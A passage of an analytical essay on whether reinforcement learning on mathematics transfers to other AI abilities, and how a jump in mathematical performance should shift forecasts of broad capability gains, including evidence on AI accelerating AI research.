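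The clearest loss came after RL on both mathematics and code. The base model solved one programming problem, which involves up to 100,000 numbers, in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model never solved it because every program it wrote ran too slowly.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the model has a fixed library of strategies, that its representation of each problem is frozen, and that the training problems do not overlap. The version that predicts scores also assumes that training does not make the model better at carrying out a strategy on the new task. The theory therefore cannot describe a model that learns a new method or learns to calculate more carefully. It is also hard to use for forecasting, because researchers would need to know which strategies the training will favour and which the new task requires.

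### From puzzles to mathematics

Strategies such as sorting a list are specific, but some operations help with almost any hard problem, including guessing and testing, checking a result, and abandoning a failed attempt. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether such operations carry over. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on mathematics. The model had learned mathematics in earlier training, but the new training contained none.

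The researchers first trained a model with supervised fine-tuning on correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning. They tested each version on 100 very hard competition-style problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Solved on a single attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% |
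| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% |
| After SFT and RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

A user who asked each question once would notice little improvement on these problems. On the easier AIME 2025, the single-attempt score rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after SFT, then changed by less than three points after RL. Most of the transfer to AIME 2025 came from the initial training in long reasoning, as in many of the experiments that train base models on mathematics.

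To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a program to label each passage of reasoning with one of nine operations. Before the puzzle training, the model almost never proposed a hypothesis or backtracked on the hard mathematics problems. After SFT it did both, although it had practised them only on puzzles. Ordinary RL then made the model calculate and check more but suppressed the exploratory operations. The table gives the average number of passages per response on the hard mathematics problems.

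| Operation | After SFT | After ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Check | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Propose a hypothesis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtrack | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The researchers think that as the model got better at the puzzles, its first approach was usually right, so changing course no longer helped. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails. To preserve the exploratory operations, they added a novelty bonus to the reward for correct solutions. Among a model's correct solutions to the same puzzle, the bonus is larger for those the SFT version would have been less likely to write, judged by their 100 least likely words. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypotheses returned to about 60% of theirs.

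The gain from the bonus itself is uncertain. The two RL versions solved 20 problems in common. The version with the bonus solved another 16 and the version without it another 9, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole process is much better evidence that puzzle training helped. But it comes from one model, and it shows transfer only from puzzles to mathematics. In experiments by Zhoujun Cheng's team, a model trained mainly on mathematics scored almost nothing on zebra puzzles.

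### Approach matters more than topic

Mathematics benchmarks usually sort problems by topic, such as algebra or probability. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also organise their work by topic. They had eight open-weight models each solve 3,800 problems. They then ran every solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded how active each part of the network was and how much it contributed to the text. A program grouped similar records without using the topic labels.

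Two language models then judged five typical solutions from each group. They found a specific shared approach, such as working through a list of cases, in 82% and 77% of the groups, compared with 6% and 11% of random collections. On the two sets of competition problems, only 1 of 86 groups consisted mainly of one topic. Asking a model to use a different approach usually moved the solution to another group, while rewording the question usually did not. The groups were only loosely separated, and no human experts checked the judges' labels, so this evidence about how models work inside is only suggestive.

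The same team followed it with a training experiment, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026). In one case, the target was probability problems that call for double counting, a method that counts the same collection in two ways and compares the results. The team trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems that use double counting, which share the target's approach, and another on probability problems solved by finding a quantity that never changes, which share its topic. They repeated this with every pairing of the two topics and two approaches, using five base models.

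Training on problems that shared the test problems' approach worked better than training on problems that shared their topic in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In these comparisons, training on the same topic lowered the Qwen model's scores by 6.3 points on average. In a second set of 20 comparisons, with geometry, number theory and two other approaches, sharing the approach again worked better every time, by an average of 14.3 points. Problems on the same topic were closer to the test problems in wording, so similar wording was a poor guide to transfer.

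A language model wrote the problems, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only those whose solutions clearly followed one approach. Ordinary problems often mix several approaches, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. The experiment also covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show which approaches a proof shares with a contract dispute or a diagnosis.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use the ones it already has. If RL only does the second, mathematics training can help with other work only where the model already had a useful method but rarely chose it.

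Researchers can test whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve by allowing it many attempts at each one. If a model solves a problem with probability *r* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues write that Yang Yue and others reported in 2025 that RL-trained models beat their base models when allowed a few attempts but solved fewer problems when allowed many. That suggests RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But a paper on ProRL, a method of prolonged RL training, reported the same year that longer training widens it.

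Ziheng Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model, Qwen trained on mathematics. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | After RL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | After RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

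The two AIME results are weaker evidence than they look, because each contest set has 30 problems and each difference is only two problems. On the 2024 set, the model lost two problems after RL. The base model had solved one of them in 3 of 1,024 attempts and the other in 1. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single success in 1,024 attempts could be a lucky guess. The gain on BoxNet is larger, and a correct sequence of moves is unlikely to come from guessing. On one BoxNet problem, the Gemma base model failed all 1,024 times and the version trained on mathematics succeeded 749 times.

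Thirty-two attempts per problem are too few to establish Maniparambil and colleagues' claim that training widened the range of problems the model can solve. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of being solved within 32 attempts. If training raises the rate to 3%, the chance rises to 62% without the model gaining any new ability.

The dispute is partly about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any effect of RL can count as reweighting. But reweighting many small choices can produce something new for practical purposes. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model picks the right one with probability 0.5 each time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10³⁰, too low to succeed in any feasible number of attempts. If RL raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the chance is about 1 in 170. To predict transfer,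 it is more useful to ask how rare a method was before training and whether the training rewarded its steps.

### A comparison with identical elements

The training experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues fits well with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice spreads only through identical elements, provided that an element can be a method of solution and not just a subject or a kind of wording. This is an interpretation, since these experiments were not designed to test the theory. Charles Judd would have expected methods to carry over, because his dart throwers carried over a principle. An old weakness of the theory is that anyone can find a shared element after seeing transfer, but this experiment avoids it because the researchers labelled the approaches before they trained the models.

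In Singley and Anderson's version of the theory, earlier training can save time or make no difference. In the strategy model, training can also do harm, because favouring A and B lowers the probability of C. Drift can cause losses too, even on tasks that share nothing obvious with the new one. The theory of identical elements has no equivalent of these losses, and SF's practice with digits did not harm his memory for letters.

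Gick and Holyoak's experiments with the fortress story show a similar separation between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. A one-sentence hint led many people to use a solution they already had. RL on mathematics may help with other subjects similarly, by making a model more likely to try a method it already has. If so, the benefit would be largest for a model that rarely uses its useful methods, and smaller for one already trained to use them.

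## What a jump in mathematics implies for a forecast

The training experiments measure how training on mathematics affects a particular model's performance on other tasks under a particular schedule. A forecaster has to decide whether a broad jump is more likely when a company announces a jump in mathematics but says little about how it trained the model. The jump in mathematics can help with that forecast even if it doesn't cause gains elsewhere. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but it helps predict them because air pressure falls more often before storms than before fine weather.

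### When an indicator is informative

A jump in mathematics is evidence of a coming broad jump only if it is more likely when a broad jump follows than when none does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a broad jump in the next two years. Suppose also that mathematics jumps in 90% of the cases where a broad jump follows and in 60% of the cases where none does. In 100 such cases, mathematics would jump in 27 of the 30 with a broad jump and 42 of the 70 without one. A jump in mathematics would therefore raise the forecast from 30% to about 39%.

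| | Broad jump follows | No broad jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics jumps | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Mathematics does not jump | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A broad jump follows in 27 of the 69 cases where mathematics jumps, so a jump in mathematics raises the forecast from 30% to 39%. If mathematics does not jump, the forecast falls to 3 in 31, or about 10%. With these figures, the absence of a jump in mathematics changes the forecast more than a jump does.

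Only the ratio of the two percentages matters. If mathematics jumped in 90% of cases both with and without a broad jump, the forecast would stay at 30%. If it jumped in 90% of cases with a broad jump but only 20% of cases without one, the forecast would rise to 66%.

Benchmark scores support a high first percentage. Almost all benchmarks correlate positively with one another, so a change that raised most abilities would very probably raise mathematics too. But a test cannot show a jump if scores are already near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so forecasters now need harder tests, such as sets of unsolved problems.

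Forecasters who disagree about what a jump in mathematics implies mostly disagree about the second percentage, the rate of false alarms. Two earlier findings suggest that this rate is high. Mathematics training usually raised mathematics scores by much more than other scores, and from July 2025, models went from about 5% to nearly 100% on Tier 4 while the general ECI rose at about its earlier pace. But the Tier 4 jump is only one case, and the other abilities may still speed up. The rate could easily be 40% or 80% instead of 60%, which would make the forecast 49% or 33%, respectively.

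### Mathematical ability generalises far

On the most optimistic view of transfer, reasoning is one skill and mathematics is its hardest test, so a system that passes will soon do well at everything else. In the discussion under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one participant cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that people were still ahead in reasoning, and concluded that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would not be better at anything else fundamental.

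*A prediction on AI and mathematics* describes how a jump in mathematics might lead to broad gains in AI capability. Pure mathematics allows almost unlimited self-play, in which a system sets itself problems and learns from solving them, so superhuman pure mathematicians should come before other superhuman systems. The essay predicts that mathematical ability will "generalize far", so superhuman applied mathematicians, including machine-learning scientists, should follow soon after. These systems would then find more efficient ways to build and train AI, and "superhuman everything" would soon follow.

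*Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written in 2026 the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, bases its forecast more on mathematical results than on mathematical skill. A better chess program is of little use outside chess, but new mathematics is useful in science, and new science is useful in engineering. The essay expects AI systems to do mathematics, science and engineering. A theorem can help an engineer even if the model that proved it could not run a laboratory. Most experimental sciences, however, are not held up by a shortage of theorems.

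The training experiments give this position some support. In the study by Ren and colleagues, training on long mathematical reasoning produced 60% of the coding gain that direct coding practice did. The main evidence against it is that models that solved most of Tier 4 still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects.

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* raises the main objection, that RL may not generalise well beyond tasks that a program can check. It replies that companies are spending billions of dollars and employing thousands of very clever people to solve this problem. They may succeed, but this reply no longer relies on the original premise that progress in mathematics brings other abilities with it, since those abilities would come from the extra money and effort.

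### Mathematics first, other work later

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works on AI alignment theory, argued that AI may spend several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he means that an AI could produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years.

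Hilton's first premise is that cheap, automatic feedback has usually led to superhuman AI without much research effort, as it did in board games. Mathematics has such feedback, and he thought it needed only two more things, both within reach: a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language.

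The second premise is that other work lacks this feedback. Someone who wants to train a model to run a small business may have to wait months to see whether its decisions were good. Hilton expects companies to collect such data eventually, because the work is valuable, but thinks they could need two to five years or more to build the means to do so.

He also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was about 0.01% of world output in 2025. OpenAI forecast that its own revenue would grow tenfold in four years. If the whole industry grew at that rate for eight years, its revenue would reach about 1% of world output by 2033. This calculation is weaker than the first two arguments, because revenue depends on how quickly customers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

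L Rudolf L's February 2025 scenario, *A history of the future*, similarly put mathematics first. A reply to Hilton quotes its predictions, which can now be compared with events.

| Scenario | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI easily wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini won gold in July 2025, solving five of the six problems |
| Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, almost entirely with AI | OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
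| The solution uses a huge search and tricks specific to one area of mathematics | About 10,000 copies of a model worked for some 88 hours and exchanged messages |
| The solution has little immediate effect outside mathematics | The general ECI continued to rise at about 19 points a year |
| AI does the mathematical part of almost any science project, mostly by 2026 and almost entirely by 2027 | In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution |

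The scenario had the right order of events and roughly the right dates, but it named the wrong company and probably put the date when researchers would hand over their mathematics too early. Three months is too short to judge its fourth prediction.

The Navier–Stokes problem had resisted mathematicians for decades, so it was harder than Hilton's definition requires, but the proof took 88 hours and the definition allows only two. The definition also requires such performance on nearly every problem, not just a few famous ones. AI has therefore probably not reached his threshold, but within 18 months it came much closer than he expected.

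Replies to Hilton questioned how far mathematics could get ahead. One suggested that a reliable method for checking informal proofs might also work for software and other tasks that are fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that such software tasks would stay close to mathematics, but expected vaguer tasks to lag. Another reply pointed out that he had deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which he had himself called salient, and that his forecast might depend heavily on leaving it out. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the lag could be much shorter than his two to five years.

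### Paying for each ability

Greg Burnham's "contingent" explanation, in which developers improve many abilities separately, leads to a third position. If he is right, the breadth of progress depends on how many abilities developers pay to improve, and a jump in mathematics shows mainly that they paid to improve mathematical ability. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, Burnham saw no reason in principle why developers couldn't cover every ability this way. He cited the writer Steve Newman, who asked how far developers could get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means training models on every kind of task they will be given.

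Burnham and Hilton differ on what a forecaster should watch. Hilton thinks other work will catch up once companies have built ways to collect slow, expensive feedback. Burnham's view implies that a rise in spending on practice environments for law would be a better sign of progress in law than any result in mathematics, and that a fall in investment would slow progress in every field.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, also see a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. An evaluation by METR, published ten days after their essay, supports them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports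 that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. These results fit both Hilton's and Burnham's positions, since both predict a gap and differ only on what would close it.

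OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, a company that improves pretraining improves many abilities at once and may not have to pay for each one separately.

Pachocki proposes tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining minimises the logarithm of perplexity on the training text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

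OpenAI's data partly support Burnham, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.5's perplexity was about the same as GPT-4.5's. Yet GPT-5.5 solved about three-quarters of Tier 4, while no model had scored above about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, months after GPT-4.5's release. Most of that gain must have come from training after pretraining, when developers choose what the model practises. Better prediction may raise many abilities together, but a jump in mathematics can happen without it.

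### Faster AI research

Mathematics could also matter indirectly. Even if a model's mathematical skill does not carry over to law or management, it could help researchers build a model that is better at everything. This argument assumes that mathematical ability speeds up AI research, that faster research speeds up progress in general, and that this progress extends to work that is hard to check.

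The evidence is best for the second step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR conducted the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

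The estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

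Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the required gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats progress as the combined result of more training compute and better methods. Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save.

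1. Suppose that better methods normally contribute half of progress and compute the other half. Progress at an overall rate of 2 is then 1 + 1. Doubling it to 4 while compute still contributes 1 means that methods must contribute 3, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
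2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work. Speeding it up two or three times takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

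Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Cotra's figure means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. If better models keep raising her figure, she argues, progress could speed up repeatedly, and a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

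Karthik Tadepalli objects that this leaves out a large increase in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises to 1.46 times its old rate, which is 46% of the full increase. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. His argument is good evidence that 80% is too high an estimate of AI's direct effect. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused part of that increase.

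OpenAI's perplexity data suggest that progress in predicting text has sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of models released since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right word rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

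OpenAI measured only 13 models, on a small sample of its own code, which is a narrow basis for claims about general abilities. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into pieces. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. Even if the acceleration is real, the data do not show whether AI caused it.

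The first step, from mathematics to AI research, has much less support. One reply to Hilton argued that AI with superhuman skill at anything easy to check could do much of the coding and some small experiments, and that fully automating research engineering might triple the pace of AI progress. Another hoped that mathematical AI would produce a theory of why neural networks work, so that researchers could design them with less trial and error. Neither reply included a test of its idea. METR's assessment covers AI help of every kind, and for most of the period it studied, Anthropic's models were weaker at mathematics than their general level, so coding is a more likely source of the acceleration than mathematics.

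The third step is uncertain too. Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it could rise without a similar improvement in open-ended work. If models cannot yet design an evaluation that METR's staff find useful, they still do some parts of AI research poorly.

### Turning the positions into percentages

Each position implies a different rate of false alarms. The table uses the same 30% starting forecast and two-year period as before, with percentages invented to fit each position's premises.

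| Position | Mathematics jumps before a broad jump | Mathematics jumps without one | Forecast after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability generalises far | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Mathematics comes first, other work years later | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| Each ability must be paid for | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| Mathematics speeds up AI research | 90% | 50% | 44% |

A forecaster who finds all four positions equally plausible should average the percentages in each of the two middle columns, which gives 90% and 55%, and a forecast of 41%. The second and third positions lead to almost the same forecast for different reasons. Their forecasts might differ over ten years, because on Hilton's view other work would have time to catch up, whatever happened to investment.

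### New concepts and set problems

Some mathematicians think that solving a stated problem is weaker evidence of general ability than inventing the concepts that make a problem worth stating. A program can check whether a proof is valid, and developers can train on the result, but no program can check whether a definition is interesting. Training on checked answers therefore does not directly reward good definitions, so a forecast of a broad jump based on a model's good definitions should be a false alarm less often.

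In January 2026, Daniel Litt told Epoch AI what he would count as a sign: an interesting new definition, a theory built around it, a question that shows good taste, or a conjecture about a phenomenon nobody had noticed. He had seen none of these from AI. He also described how mathematicians "make friends" with a new object by working through examples and special cases until they have an intuition for how it behaves. Models could look up the paper that introduced an object, but he thought they could not get to know it without a new round of training. Getting to know an object in this way is close to learning from experience, which models began to do in a board game later that year.

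Suppose that, among cases where mathematics has already jumped, models invent useful concepts in 50% of those that lead to a broad jump and 20% of those that do not. These figures are also hypothetical. Seeing models invent useful concepts would then raise the forecast of a broad jump from 39% to 62%. A second jump on problems given to the models would add much less, because whatever caused the first jump would probably cause the second too.

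The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may already contain such evidence. Litt said in January that a proof would presumably need objects and theories that did not yet exist. If he was right, these were invented in 2026, and how many came from Claude rather than Levent Alpöge matters for a forecast.

Invention is also an imperfect test. Litt describes a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one, and says a new technique is arguably a hundred known things put together. A model could produce a definition that mathematicians like by recombining existing ones. Judges may also change their standards after seeing what a model has done. Litt acknowledges this danger in rating the difficulty of a problem that AI has solved.

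### Forecasts with dates

A forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and a clear test. A 2025 reply to Hilton gave about a 50% chance of superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026, but it didn't define "superhuman", so people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. The forecasts below are easier to judge.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Probability or estimate | Position in early December 2026 |
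|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| The same | Paul Christiano | 8% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years of January 2026 | Daniel Litt | About 15% | Happened in November 2026 |
| AI solves no Millennium Prize problem on its own within ten years of January 2026 | Daniel Litt | Stated as a prediction | OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
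| AI speeds up AI progress in 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 times | METR estimates about 2 times at Anthropic, from all causes |
| AI can write top-level papers in number theory by March 2030 | Daniel Litt | 25% | Undecided |

The first two come from *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which records a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The Brier score, a standard way to compare forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Yudkowsky scores (1 − 0.16)², or 0.71, and Christiano scores 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

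Litt's 15% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis scores 0.72. Spread evenly over ten years, 15% is about 1.6% a year, and the proof came in the first year. One such miss proves little, since unlikely things do happen. But Litt also expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in ten years, and AI played a major part in solving three within eleven months.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the forecast about research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 than to 2, so Greenblatt may be only slightly wrong.

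Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, has the most careful terms. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets them out. By March 2030, the best models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They must do so without detailed guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt will judge the result, and he told Epoch AI that the models must be able to do it repeatedly.

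Litt offered odds of three to one in March 2025, which implies a 25% chance that AI would succeed. In January 2026 he thought that was a little low. A month later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). A prediction market on the same question put the chance at 63% in April, before that autumn's proofs.

Litt now also thinks the bet is a poor test of the question he wanted to answer, which was whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research in general. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year without making others redundant, because mathematicians are good at different things. A model might be like one of these mathematicians.

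None of these forecasts is about breadth. Most of them underestimated mathematics, but they may have been right or wrong about everything else. To test whether a jump in mathematics predicts broad jumps, forecasters would have to publish, before the next jump, the probability that at least five of the nine domains will jump within two years if mathematics jumps, and the probability if it does not. A forecaster who gives equal probabilities does not think that mathematics is an indicator.
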